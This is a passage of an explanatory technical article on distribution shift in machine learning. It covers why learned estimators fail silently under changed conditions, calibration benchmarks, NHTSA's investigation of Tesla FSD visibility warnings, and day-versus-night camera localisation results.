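# Distribution shift between training and use: why learned estimators fail silently, and what a few target examples can repair

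## Estimators, observation models and the kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning system was trained on and the data it is used on. It occurs, for example, when a spam filter trained on one year's email runs on the next year's, or when a vision system trained on daylight images is used in a vehicle at night. The system still produces answers, but some of them are now wrong. Statisticians have long studied special cases of the problem, chiefly bias in who ends up in a survey. Most of the machine-learning work dates from after 2000.

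Many such systems estimate a quantity y from an *observation* x. The observation is the sensor's output, such as a camera image or a single brightness reading, and y is a fact about the world, such as the camera's position. An *estimator* is a function f, learned from examples, that maps x to an estimate f(x) of y. Each *labelled example* is a pair (x, y) whose *label*, y, somebody has determined by other means, such as with a tape measure or a surveying instrument.

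A *loss* assigns a number to each error. The usual loss for positions is the squared error, (f(x) − y)², and the usual loss for categories is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The *risk* of an estimator is its expected loss over a distribution of pairs (x, y). *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) uses the zero-one loss, under which the risk is the probability of misclassification.

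Everything then depends on which distribution. The *source* distribution P produces the abundant training data, n examples of it. The *target* distribution Q produces the data on which people will use the estimator, and from it they have m labelled examples, where m is small and may be zero. One estimator therefore has two risks:

R_P(f) = E_P[loss(f(x), y)]

R_Q(f) = E_Q[loss(f(x), y)]

Here E_P and E_Q are the averages over pairs from P and Q, respectively. The user cares about R_Q, but the developer can easily measure only R_P.

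Even a perfect estimator may have a risk above zero, because noise can keep x from determining y exactly. The *excess risk* is the target risk minus the lowest attainable target risk, which is the part that better learning could remove. *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (Zamolodtchikov, 2026) treats the case y = g(x) + noise, where the noise averages zero and does not depend on x. Under squared error, the noise then cancels and the excess risk is E_Q[(f(x) − g(x))²], the mean squared difference between the learned function f and the true function g over the target's observations.

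The standard check on an estimator is a held-out test. The developer sets aside some of the source examples, fits f on the rest, and averages the loss over the held-out examples. Those losses are independent draws with mean R_P(f), so their average approaches R_P(f) as the held-out set grows, with a typical error proportional to one over the square root of the set's size. The test uses no data from Q, so inferring low error in use from low held-out error requires the further premise that Q is the same as P, which no amount of source data can establish. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, call this the "closed-world assumption" and report that developers often make it for training, testing and run-time data alike.

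### Which factor changes

To say how Q differs from P, it helps to take the joint distribution of x and y apart. There are two ways to do it, and both are exact:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

In the first form, p(x) is how often each observation occurs, and p(y|x) is the distribution of true values given that observation. An estimator summarizes p(y|x); under squared error, the best possible f(x) is the mean of p(y|x). In the second form, p(y) is how often each state of the world occurs, and p(x|y), the *observation model*, is the distribution of observations that state produces. For a camera, the observation model describes which images a place produces under a given light and through a given lens.

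Moreno-Torres and colleagues sort problems by which way the causation runs. In card fraud the customer's behaviour determines the label, so x comes first. In medical diagnosis the disease produces the symptoms, so y comes first. Finding a position from an image belongs with diagnosis, since the place produces the image. Physical changes accordingly enter through the second form: a robot that moves to other rooms changes p(y), while a new lamp or a dirty lens changes p(x|y). But the estimator depends on p(y|x), which Bayes' rule builds out of the other three factors:

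p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y) / p(x)

A change in where the robot goes or how the sensor behaves may or may not affect p(y|x). The kinds of shift are named according to which factor changed and which stayed the same.

- *Covariate shift*: p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. ("Covariate" is a statistician's word for an input variable.)
- *Label shift*: p(y) changes and the observation model p(x|y) stays the same.
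- *Conditional shift*: p(y|x) itself changes.

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) tabulates the three kinds of shift, as the literature usually defines them, against the four factors, and these definitions leave half of the cells blank. The same change can therefore belong to two kinds at once.

### A robot in a corridor

A robot with one sensor works in a corridor 10 m long, with a lamp at one end. The sensor reads brightness x when the robot is y metres from the lamp. During the day, x = 10 − y, so the reading is 10 beside the lamp and 0 at the far end. A learning program recovers the inverse rule, f(x) = 10 − x, exactly from daytime examples. Nine-tenths of those examples come from the half of the corridor near the lamp, because the robot seldom had work in the far half.

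**Case A.** At night the robot works at the other end and spends nine-tenths of its time in the far half. The lamp and sensor are unchanged, and noise is negligible. Low readings used to be rare and are now common, so p(x) has changed, but a reading of 4 still means 6 m, so p(y|x) has not. This is covariate shift, and it is harmless because f was already right everywhere. It is also label shift, because the distribution of the robot's positions has changed while the observation model has stayed the same. González and colleagues describe the same overlap for two classes that never produce the same reading. Changing how common each class is then changes p(x) but not which class a reading indicates. They treat the overlap as an ambiguity and remove it by requiring p(x|y) to change in covariate shift.

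**Case B.** The robot moves as it does in the daytime, but the lamp is dimmer, so now x = 5 − y/2. At 2 m from the lamp the sensor reads 4, and the estimator returns 10 − 4 = 6 m, an error of 4 m. In general it returns 5 + y/2, so the error is 5 m beside the lamp and falls to zero at the far end. If the robot's time is spread evenly within each half of the corridor, the target risk is 13.3 square metres, a typical error of 3.7 m, even though the estimator had zero error in its held-out test. This is conditional shift, because p(y) is the same as before but the observation model has changed, and p(y|x) has changed as a result.

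| | p(x) | p(y given x) | p(y) | p(x given y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, robot at the other end | changes | same | changes | same |
| Case B, lamp dimmed | changes | changes | same | changes |

In the first factorisation, both factors change in case B. Moreno-Torres and colleagues separated such shifts from the ordinary kinds because they considered them "impossible to solve". That is fair for arbitrary changes, since the source data may then be irrelevant to the target. Case B is much milder than its row in the table suggests, because a single number, the factor by which the lamp has dimmed, describes the whole change. In the second factorisation, only one factor changes. How hard a shift is to repair depends more on how simply one can describe it than on how many factors it changes.

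Real changes also occur together, as when the robot goes to the far end and the lamp is dim. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, suggests that covariate shift and label shift are popular because they are intuitive and easy to compute with, and notes that critics find either one alone insufficient for common tasks. He studies a wider class of shifts that arises when one of the two follows the other.

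### Density ratio and support

To see how far p(x) moved in case A, suppose a cruder sensor gives only two readings, bright in the near half and dim in the far half. By day (the source), bright has probability 0.9 and dim has probability 0.1. At night (the target), these probabilities are reversed. The *density ratio* q(x)/p(x) is how many times as often an observation occurs in the target as in the source. It is 0.9/0.1 = 9 for dim and 1/9 for bright.

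With these numbers one can see how covariate shift does damage when the estimator is not perfect. Let its average loss be 1 on bright readings and 5 on dim ones. The source risk is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. The target risk is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.6. The estimator is no worse on either reading than it was by day, but its weak spot now comes up nine times as often. (Multiplying each source loss by its density ratio before averaging also gives 4.6, and correction by importance weighting rests on this.)

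The *support* of a distribution is the set of observations that it can produce. For continuous observations, *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) defines x as belonging to the support if every neighbourhood of x, however small, has positive probability. If the robot had never entered the far half by day, dim would lie outside the source support. Its density ratio would be 0.9 divided by zero, and no weighting of the bright examples could make up for the missing dim ones.

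That variant of case A also raises a difficulty with the definition of covariate shift. If P never produces a certain x, then p(y|x) under P can be anything at that x. Chen and Xia prove that its average over a target distribution that extends beyond the source support is arbitrary. We then cannot tell from the data whether p(y|x) "stayed the same". An engineer who knows the sensor can tell, because the law x = 10 − y holds along the whole corridor, but the examples don't contain this knowledge about lamps.

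In *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009, edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues), Shai Ben-David takes the same point further. He calls the covariate shift assumption "practically vacuous" unless one also restricts the possible rules linking x to y. His example is a training set in which every label is 1 and a test set in which every label is 0. If the two sets occupy different regions, one fixed rule can fit both, as the assumption requires, but nothing learned in one region carries over to the other. In the corridor, the restriction is that f is linear, and without some assumption about f, nobody could extend it from the bright half into the dim half.

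Chen and Xia's remedy is a different measure of conditional shift. They pair source observations with target observations by optimal transport, which roughly means moving one distribution onto the other with the least total movement, and compare the labels within each pair. This measure is defined whatever the supports are, and it lets them bound the target error. However, it does not quite answer the original question. Suppose the daytime readings are spread evenly over 5 to 10 and the night readings over 0 to 5. The measure is then 5 m even though the sensor is the same, because any pairing joins readings that are 5 units apart on average.

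Noise can also change which kinds of shift case A involves. Suppose the two-value sensor gives the wrong reading one time in five. By day, a dim reading comes from the far half with probability 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), about 31%, so the best guess is that the robot is near the lamp. At night the probability is 0.72/(0.72 + 0.02), about 97%, and the same guess is nearly always wrong. The sensor behaves the same way day and night, so this is still label shift, but it is no longer covariate shift because p(y|x) has changed.

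### Where the names come from

The statistician Hidetoshi Shimodaira coined "covariate shift" for the title of *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). He had in mind sample surveys and designed experiments, where inputs are distributed differently in the sample than in the population. He showed that, with plentiful data, the density ratio is the best weight when the assumed form of the model is wrong, and equal weights are best when it is right. In his comments for Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Shimodaira recalls a workshop at which Shun-ichi Amari asked why it was called covariate shift, and concludes that his attempt to indicate the context had been "a failure".

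Their book also gave the field the term *dataset shift*, for any difference between the joint distributions in training and in use. In its opening chapter, Amos Storkey adds domain shift, where the measurement itself changes. He assumes that y has a fixed relation to an underlying observation that nobody sees directly, and that the map from this observation to the recorded x can differ between source and target. Case B is a domain shift in which the underlying observation is the reading under the undimmed lamp, 10 − y, and the map halves it.

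Later papers use these terms inconsistently, so readers need to check each paper's definitions. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found six other names for dataset shift, and one published definition of covariate shift in which p(y|x) changes, whereas the usual definition holds it fixed. Label shift is also called prior probability shift, target shift and class-prior change, among other names. For a change in p(y|x), *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses both "concept shift" and "conditional shift", while Zamolodtchikov uses "posterior drift" and adds the condition that p(x) stays fixed. The worst inconsistency is in "conditional shift", which means a change in the observation model p(x|y) in *Causal Generative Domain Adaptation Networks* (2018) and *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* (2020). Case B is a conditional shift in either sense, but the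 noisy version of case A is one only in the first sense, because p(y|x) changes and p(x|y) does not.

Hodge and colleagues give a vision model trained by day and used at night as an example of covariate shift, and González and colleagues say the same of a change in the light reaching a camera. Both definitions require p(y|x) to stay the same, and whether it does when the light changes depends on what is being estimated. A dark picture of a stop sign still shows a stop sign, and probably no daytime picture with the same pixels showed anything else, so the label is reasonable for recognising signs. In the corridor, brightness is the only evidence of position, so dimming the lamp changes p(y|x), and a reading of 4 that meant 6 m under the full lamp means 2 m under the dimmed one. Hodge and colleagues also list, among the causes of covariate shift, a software module that assumes Celsius in a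 system that assumes Fahrenheit. By their own definition that looks like a mistake, because the same number stands for a different temperature on each scale. A reading of 30 is a hot day in Celsius but below freezing in Fahrenheit.

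## Why a learned estimator gives no warning when conditions change

When the lamp dimmed in case B, the robot's typical error rose from zero to 3.7 m and nothing in its output showed it. This is a *silent failure*, meaning a large rise in error with no matching change in the estimator's reported confidence or in any alarm. *Failing Loudly*, an empirical study of methods for detecting dataset shift, starts from the observation that machine-learning systems "tend to fail silently". Engineers try to build in warnings by training the estimator to report a confidence, comparing several estimators, or adding a filter that tracks its own error. All of these can miss case B, for different reasons.

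### Confidence comes from the same examples

Suppose the brightness sensor's noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 units. By day, the estimator f(x) = 10 − x then has a typical error of 0.2 m. The developer can train a second output, σ(x), to predict the size of that error. Since the noise is the same everywhere, the program learns σ(x) = 0.2 m for every reading from 0 to 10. At night, 2 m from the dimmed lamp, the sensor reads 4 and the robot reports a position of 6 ± 0.2 m.

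Better training would not have helped. By day, a reading of 4 did mean 6 m, give or take 0.2 m, so σ is correct for the source. And since σ depends only on x, it must be the same for the same reading, whatever the state of the lamp. Each night reading would be ordinary by day, but hardly any exceed 5, so they do look odd as a group. Alarms built from unlabelled data exploit such differences.

Readings outside the source support are a different matter. There the training examples do not constrain the function at all, and one might hope that confidence would at least fall. For a common type of classifier the opposite happens, as Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved. Such a network computes a score s_k(x) for each class k and turns the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function:

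p_k(x) = exp(s_k(x)) / Σ_r exp(s_r(x))

The confidence is the largest p_k. The network uses ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that it divides the space of observations into finitely many regions, and within each region every score is a linear function of x plus a constant.

When an observation x is multiplied by a growing factor α, the point αx eventually enters one region and stays there, because the regions are convex and finite in number. Within that region, each score changes at its own constant rate as α grows. The lead of the class with the highest rate therefore grows without limit, and the softmax confidence in that class tends to 1. The proof covers almost every direction, under the mild condition that no two classes share the same linear part within a region.

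Suppose a two-class version of the corridor classifier chooses between the near half and the far half, with a score difference of x − 5, where x is the sensor reading. A reading of 4 gives "far" with 73% confidence. If somebody at the far end shines a torch on the sensor and the reading jumps to 20, the classifier returns "near" with 99.99997% confidence. *Temperature scaling*, a popular correction, divides all scores by a constant T that the developer chooses on held-out source data. With T = 2, the confidence under the torch is still 99.94%, and for any fixed T it approaches 100% as the reading grows.

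The theorem assumes that observations can grow without bound, but pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues therefore also scaled up the pixel values in images of random noise until the networks became confident, then forced the values back into the valid range. Across four image datasets, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images still received a confidence above 95%. The effect was milder for ordinary unfamiliar images. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, had a mean confidence of 0.95 on its own test images and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes.

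High confidence far from the training data is a property of the architecture. In radial basis function networks, whose scores are sums of bumps centred on the training examples, the scores shrink with distance from those examples, and the confidence falls to that of a uniform guess. A ReLU network can also be trained to give low confidence on noise images. This lowered the mean confidence on house numbers to 0.26, but it stayed at 0.76 on CIFAR-100, whose photographs are similar to the training images but belong to other classes. None of these remedies helps in case B, where the readings are not far from the training data.

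### Ensembles share their data

An *ensemble* is a group of estimators whose average serves as the estimate and whose disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty. In the usual recipe, every member is a network of the same design that learns from the same examples, starting from different random values. Write the estimate of member i as

f_i(x) = y + b + e_i

where b is the error that all members have in common and e_i is the member's own. Averaging shrinks the e_i, and the spread among members measures them. The shared part b cancels out of every difference between two members, so it has no effect on the spread, however large it is. In case B, every member has learned 10 − x from daytime data. At a reading of 4 they all return about 6 m, b is 4 m, and the ensemble reports near-perfect agreement.

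Ensembles do better when the source data don't determine the answer for every reading. If the robot had never entered the far half by day, flexible networks would extend the rule to dim readings in different ways, and their predictions would diverge where there were no examples. In case B, the daytime examples determine an answer for every reading, but those answers are wrong at night. Useful disagreement then has to come from information that does not depend on the lamp.

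### A tracking filter and its error bars

The robot's wheels are such a source. An odometer counts their turns and so measures how far the robot has moved, though not where it started. The standard way to combine the two is a *Kalman filter*, which keeps a position estimate ŷ and an error variance V. (For a robot with several unknowns, V is a covariance matrix.) Let u be the movement that the odometer reports, w² the assumed variance of the odometer's error, and s² the assumed variance of the error in f(x). At each step the filter predicts, compares and corrects:

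ŷ⁻ = ŷ + u,  V⁻ = V + w²

d = f(x) − ŷ⁻

ŷ = ŷ⁻ + K d,  V = (1 − K) V⁻,  where K = V⁻ / (V⁻ + s²)

The reading x enters only through d, which engineers call the *innovation*, and d enters only the line for ŷ. The formula for V contains nothing but the assumed variances. V therefore goes through exactly the same values by night as by day, whether the readings fit the predictions or not. (In the extended Kalman filter, a version for curved models, the readings can influence V, but only through the point at which the filter approximates the curve by a straight line.)

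Suppose the filter starts at night, with no prior knowledge of position, while the robot stands 2 m from the dimmed lamp. Every reading is about 4, so every estimate is about 6 m. After 100 readings with s = 0.2 m, V has shrunk to 0.04/100, a standard deviation of 2 cm. The actual error is 4 m, 200 times as large. The readings are consistent with one another and the odometer correctly shows that the robot is standing still, so the filter has no contradiction to detect.

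Movement can produce a warning. If the robot drives from 2 m to 3 m, the reading falls from 4 to 3.5 and the estimate rises from 6 m to 6.5 m. The odometer measured one metre, so the filter predicted 7 m, and the innovation d, the estimate minus the prediction, is −0.5 m. An *innovation test* divides the size of d by its expected standard deviation, √(V⁻ + s²), and raises an alarm if the ratio exceeds a threshold, often about 3. The table assumes an odometer standard deviation of 5 cm over one metre.

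| Situation | Innovation | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Filter starts after the dimming, robot stands at 2 m | 0 | 0 |
| Robot then drives from 2 m to 3 m between readings | −0.5 m | 2.4 |
| Robot instead drives from 2 m to 4 m between readings | −1.0 m | 4.7 |
| Lamp dims suddenly while the filter is running, robot at 2 m | +4 m | 20 |
| Filter starts after a new lamp adds 2 units of light everywhere | 0 | 0, however far the robot drives |

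In the last row, the estimator is 2 m off at every position. Because the error is constant, it cancels when one position estimate is subtracted from another, so comparing the estimated movement with the odometer cannot reveal it. The error would show only if the robot came within 2 m of the original lamp, where the estimate becomes negative and falls outside the corridor. The innovation test catches changes that make the apparent motion wrong, but misses those that produce a false but physically possible track.

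Slow changes also go undetected. A working filter has to allow for some movement that the odometer misses. Suppose it allows 5 cm between readings, and the lamp dims evenly over a thousand readings while the robot stands at 2 m. The estimate then drifts from 2 m to 6 m with an average innovation of about 2 cm, against an expected scatter of 23 cm. A filter that assumes a large odometer error can miss sudden changes too. If an engineer expects wheel slip and sets the odometer's standard deviation to half a metre per metre travelled, the −0.5 m innovation is within the expected range.

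An alarm also does not identify what went wrong. If a robot really is at 6 m under the full lamp, but its wheels slip so that it advances only half a metre while they turn through a metre, it produces the same readings and innovation as the robot under the dimmed lamp.

### Measurements of calibration under shift

Most of the evidence on how silently real estimators fail comes from image classifiers, and researchers usually report it as *expected calibration error*. They sort the predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. A classifier that is 90% confident on average and right 70% of the time has an expected calibration error of at least 0.2.

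In the classic benchmark, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a collection of web photographs in a thousand classes. They then tested the networks on 80 distorted versions of the test images, made with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five intensities. The table gives the calibration error for the median version and for the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions exceeded.

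| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Ovadia and colleagues found that accuracy and calibration both got worse with every method as the corruption grew. Temperature scaling worked well on clean images and mild corruptions but lost much of its benefit on severe ones. Ensembles held up best, and five members gave most of the gain. Doubling the width of a single network did not reproduce this gain, so it does not come from size alone. Presumably the members' own errors, the e_i, make up a good part of the total error when the images are blurred or noisy, so disagreement between members is informative. Ensembles did not have the same advantage on a dataset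 of ad clicks. When Ovadia and colleagues replaced some of its input categories at random, the median calibration error was 0.097 for the plain network, 0.100 for the ensemble and 0.113 after temperature scaling.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older network designs with three more recent ones (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT). On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the recent networks were underconfident. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.094, while an older vision transformer with 81.8% accuracy had an error of 0.038. On a fresh set of photographs gathered by the original ImageNet procedure, calibration error rose by between 0.016 and 0.051 for the older networks and fell by between 0.022 and 0.037 for the recent ones.

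Much of this apparent progress against silent failure comes from two errors cancelling. In every network tested, shift raised confidence relative to accuracy. A network that starts out underconfident therefore becomes well calibrated before it becomes overconfident, even as its accuracy falls. Correcting the underconfidence on source data removes the offsetting error. For EVA, temperature scaling increased calibration error by 0.018 and 0.034 at the two highest corruption levels, compared with no correction. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned the networks on photographs of skin lesions, calibration error again rose with classification error, even in the recent designs. They attribute the robustness on ImageNet to the vast amount of similar data in the networks' earlier training, so a developer with an unusual camera or setting can't rely on it.

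Artificial corruptions may also be a poor guide to real changes. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts, including changes of mammography scanner and tissue stain, and wildlife cameras in new places. Under shift, classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models (large networks with broad prior training) were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and ensembles were better calibrated than single models. This fits the skin-lesion result, since a network can start out better calibrated and still get worse under shift.

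Most surprisingly, Roschewitz and colleagues found that single models were better calibrated under shift when the data for setting the temperature included a few pictures of textures unrelated to the task, about one for every ten source images. This worked at least as well as a method designed specifically for shift, though it often worsened calibration on the source. In ensembles, adding the textures often made calibration worse, and they recommend calibrating each member on source data before averaging.

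The problem is still open in late 2026. *TrustMix* (2026), a method that uses only source data for calibration, had the lowest or joint-lowest calibration error on the most severe corruptions of CIFAR and ImageNet. Other methods beat it in some comparisons on log loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily.

Classifiers seldom fail completely silently under shift, because their confidence usually falls, though by less than their accuracy. These figures may be too reassuring for a position estimator like the one in the corridor. A blurred photograph, like the darkened stop sign, looks unlike the training images, but a reading under the dimmed lamp looks like a normal reading from another position.

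### Tesla's visibility warnings

A manufacturer can also build a separate alarm that monitors the quality of the observations. Tesla did this for "Full Self-Driving" (FSD), a driver-assistance system that drives the car under the driver's supervision. When Tesla began dropping radar and relying on cameras alone in mid-2021, it added a *degradation detection system* to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether that alarm fails to sound when it should.

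NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024. The opening summary, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), lists four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury. By 18 March 2026 the count had reached nine, and the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) describes as the last investigative step.

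NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the closing summary of the first phase, gives the reasons for the upgrade. In the crashes the agency had reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that were impairing the cameras, gave no alert until immediately before the crash, or both. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar surroundings where FSD gave no alert or gave one too late for the driver to react. In each of these, FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

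Tesla has since updated its degradation detection system. It began developing the update on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report of the fatal crash of 28 November 2023. By Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though it would not necessarily have prevented them. Tesla claimed no effect on the other six.

When NHTSA upgraded its investigation to an engineering analysis, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. In the opening summary, the agency extended its concern to the alarm "both as originally deployed and later updated". It also raised the estimated number of vehicles from 2.4 million to 3.2 million and added six recent incidents for study. Tesla described gaps in its data and labelling that the agency believes could have led to under-reporting, so the true number of crashes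 may be higher.

On 2 July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 further requests, in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). In one, it asks about two versions of the alarm, the "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and the "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It wants the size of their training sets, the number of training examples with fog, glare or dust, and the counts of missed detections and false alarms. The wording implies that the alarm is itself a learned classifier. If so, it has the same weakness as any learned confidence, and its response to a kind of bad visibility that was rare in training is unpredictable. In another request, about the step after detection, the agency asks why Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024.

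Tesla asked for more time, and on 6 August NHTSA moved the deadline for eight of the 24 answers to 23 September (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). Those eight included the crash-by-crash data and the description of driver alerts. The answer about training sets was still due on 12 August. Public reports up to early December 2026 show no recall and no decision to close the case.

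So far, NHTSA has not determined that a missing alert caused any of the crashes, nor has it attributed them to a mismatch between training and use. It calls the failure to detect and warn an "alleged defect" and writes that drivers "may have been unaware" of the conditions.

Glare can also remove the information an estimator needs, which dimming the lamp does not. Under the dimmed lamp, a reading of 4 still determines the position, and the rule y = 10 − 2x would recover it exactly. If sunlight holds the sensor at its maximum of 10 wherever the robot is, the estimator returns 0 m, and no rule can recover the position because the reading no longer depends on it. Glare on a camera can likewise wipe out the part of the image that contains the car ahead. Tesla said in April 2025 that a technique it calls "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation from glare, which would mean that the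 sensor still captures the information and later processing discards it. NHTSA has asked for the test results. Where the information is gone, more training cannot restore the car ahead, but it can teach an alarm to recognise glare so that the driver takes over or the vehicle slows down in time.

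## Measuring the loss: cameras mapped by day and used at night

Measuring how much accuracy a camera system loses in poor light requires *target ground truth*, meaning observations from the conditions of use, each with a true value determined without relying on the estimator. The average loss on these examples minus the average loss in the held-out source test estimates R_Q(f) − R_P(f), the increase in expected loss due to the shift. Crash counts do not show this difference.

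Researchers have made this measurement for *camera localisation*, which means working out from an image where the camera was. The quantity y is a *pose*, which consists of three position coordinates and three orientation angles. The estimator relies on a *map* built from images of the same place with known poses. In the benchmarks below, the map images were taken by day, and the test images, or *queries*, were taken both by day and at night.

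Most benchmarks count a query as correct if the estimated pose is within 0.25 m and 2 degrees of the true pose. The share of correct queries is one minus the risk under a zero-one loss. The average squared error would be a poor summary because a few estimates in the wrong street would dominate it. However, the share treats a miss of 30 cm the same as a miss of 300 m, so benchmarks also report the share within looser thresholds. A share p measured on m independent queries has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/m). At p = 0.5, that is 5 percentage points for 98 queries and 0.6 points for 7,179, the sizes of two night sets discussed below. The real uncertainty is larger because images from the same walk are not independent.

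### How an image becomes a pose

A *pose regressor* is a network that takes an image and returns the pose directly, like the corridor robot's f(x) on a larger scale. The design is simple but inaccurate. In *R-SCoRe* (2025), Jiang, Wang and colleagues compared several designs in a department store. On every floor, PoseNet, a well-known pose regressor, placed at most 0.4% of the queries within even 1 m and 5 degrees of the true pose.

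*Scene coordinate regression* splits the task in two. For each pixel position u, a network predicts the 3D point w that the pixel shows, and geometry then gives the pose. During training the pose is known, as a rotation A and a translation t, so the program can project the predicted point back into the image and measure how far it lands from the pixel:

e = ‖u − π(K(Aw + t))‖

K describes the lens and sensor, and π divides by depth to turn a 3D point into a pixel position. During use, the pose is unknown, so a solver searches for the A and t that make e small for as many pixels as possible. Because many of the predicted points are wrong, the solver computes candidate poses from small random sets of pixels, counts how many other pixels fit each candidate, and keeps the one that fits the most. This is called *RANSAC*.

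*Feature matching* uses the same solver but gets its 3D points by comparing images. Software finds distinctive spots in the map images, such as window corners, and describes the appearance of each one with a list of numbers. Where the same spot appears in several map images, triangulation gives its 3D position. For a query, a *retrieval* network picks the most similar map images, often 50, and a *matcher* pairs their spots with spots in the query. A common combination uses the SuperPoint network to find and describe the spots and the LightGlue network to match them, inside the HLoc toolbox.

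*ImLoc* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the map images themselves and adds an estimated depth for each pixel. Its matcher, RoMa, is *dense*, meaning that it looks for a counterpart for every pixel instead of for selected points, so the map-maker doesn't have to decide in advance which points will be recognisable later.

### What darkness changes in the observation model

The simplest change is in brightness. Some localisation methods compare pixel values directly and assume that a surface looks equally bright in the map image and the query. Clement and Kelly (2017), in *How to Train a CAT*, note that this assumption fails when the camera adjusts its sensitivity or colour balance, when the light in the scene changes, and when a shiny surface is seen from a different angle. A uniform dimming changes each pixel value I to aI + b, with the same a and b for the whole image. Case B in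 the corridor is a uniform dimming with a = 1/2 and b = 0.

Night in a city is not. Shadows vanish or move, and street lamps light walls from below or from the side. A window that was darker than the wall around it by day may be brighter at night, so even the direction of the contrast changes. Two numbers cannot describe this, and the description needs the shape and material of everything in view. (Whether the result counts as covariate shift is a question for labelled examples.)

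Darkness also adds noise and blur. The random variation in a sensor's photon count grows only with the square root of the count, so a hundredth of the light means a tenth of the signal-to-noise ratio. A longer exposure collects more photons but blurs the image if the camera is moving. In *Benchmarking 6DOF Outdoor Visual Localization in Changing Conditions*, Toft, Sattler and colleagues (2017) found that localisation from cameras on a car in Oxford worked slightly better on a rainy night than on a dry one. They attribute the difference to the cameras' longer exposure on the dry night.

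### The first benchmarks: Aachen and RobotCar

Before this work, benchmark builders usually obtained true poses by matching the queries to the map with the same kind of software they wanted to test. Any image the software could not match was left out, so the benchmarks contained mostly easy images. When Toft and colleagues tried to add night photographs of Aachen to a 3D model in this way, the poses were highly inaccurate, so they marked 10 to 30 matching points by hand in each of 98 night photographs. These poses were still uncertain by about 36 cm, so they loosened the two stricter position thresholds for the night queries. For the RobotCar dataset, recorded from the car in Oxford, they aligned laser scans instead.

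Active Search, a leading feature-matching method of the time, placed 96.6% of the Aachen day queries within 5 m and 10 degrees, but only 43.9% of the night queries. On RobotCar, its share at the same thresholds fell from 90.4% by day to 4.3% at night. Rain and snow reduced accuracy far less than darkness did, because the building fronts that filled most of the images still looked much the same.

Aachen is now of little use for telling the best methods apart. On its later version, which has 191 night queries, ImLoc localizes 74.3% of them within 0.25 m and 2 degrees, and 99.0% within 5 m and 10 degrees. *Improving Local Feature Matching by Entropy-inspired Scale Adaptability and Flow-endowed Local Consistency*, a 2026 paper on matching, calls the benchmark "already highly saturated" and reports 77.0% and 99.5% for DKM, an older dense matcher. The 2.7-point difference at the strict threshold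 is about five photographs.

### Five sites in Oxford

*Seeing in the Dark* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2025) introduced a harder test, Oxford Day-and-Night. Two people walked around five sites in Oxford between 4 and 10 pm, wearing Meta's Aria glasses, which record video and motion. Meta's software used both to place all the recordings in one coordinate frame. Wang and colleagues found that the resulting 3D points were on average 6.7 cm from laser scans. The dataset has 5,466 daytime map images, 2,819 daytime queries and 7,179 night queries.

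The next table gives average scores over the five sites. Jiang and colleagues published these scores with ImLoc in January 2026 and took the R-SCoRe row from Wang and colleagues.

| System | What it learned or stored from the site's day images | Day, 0.25 m and 2° | Night, 0.25 m and 2° | Night, 1 m and 10° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-SCoRe (scene coordinate regression) | A network trained to predict 3D points | 41.9% | 2.7% | 12.3% |
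| SuperPoint with LightGlue | A map of 3D points | 95.4% | 49.6% | 61.7% |
| ImLoc | The images, with depths | 97.9% | 74.8% | 83.1% |

(The five site scores behind the 49.6% actually average 49.8%, so one of the published numbers contains a small slip.)

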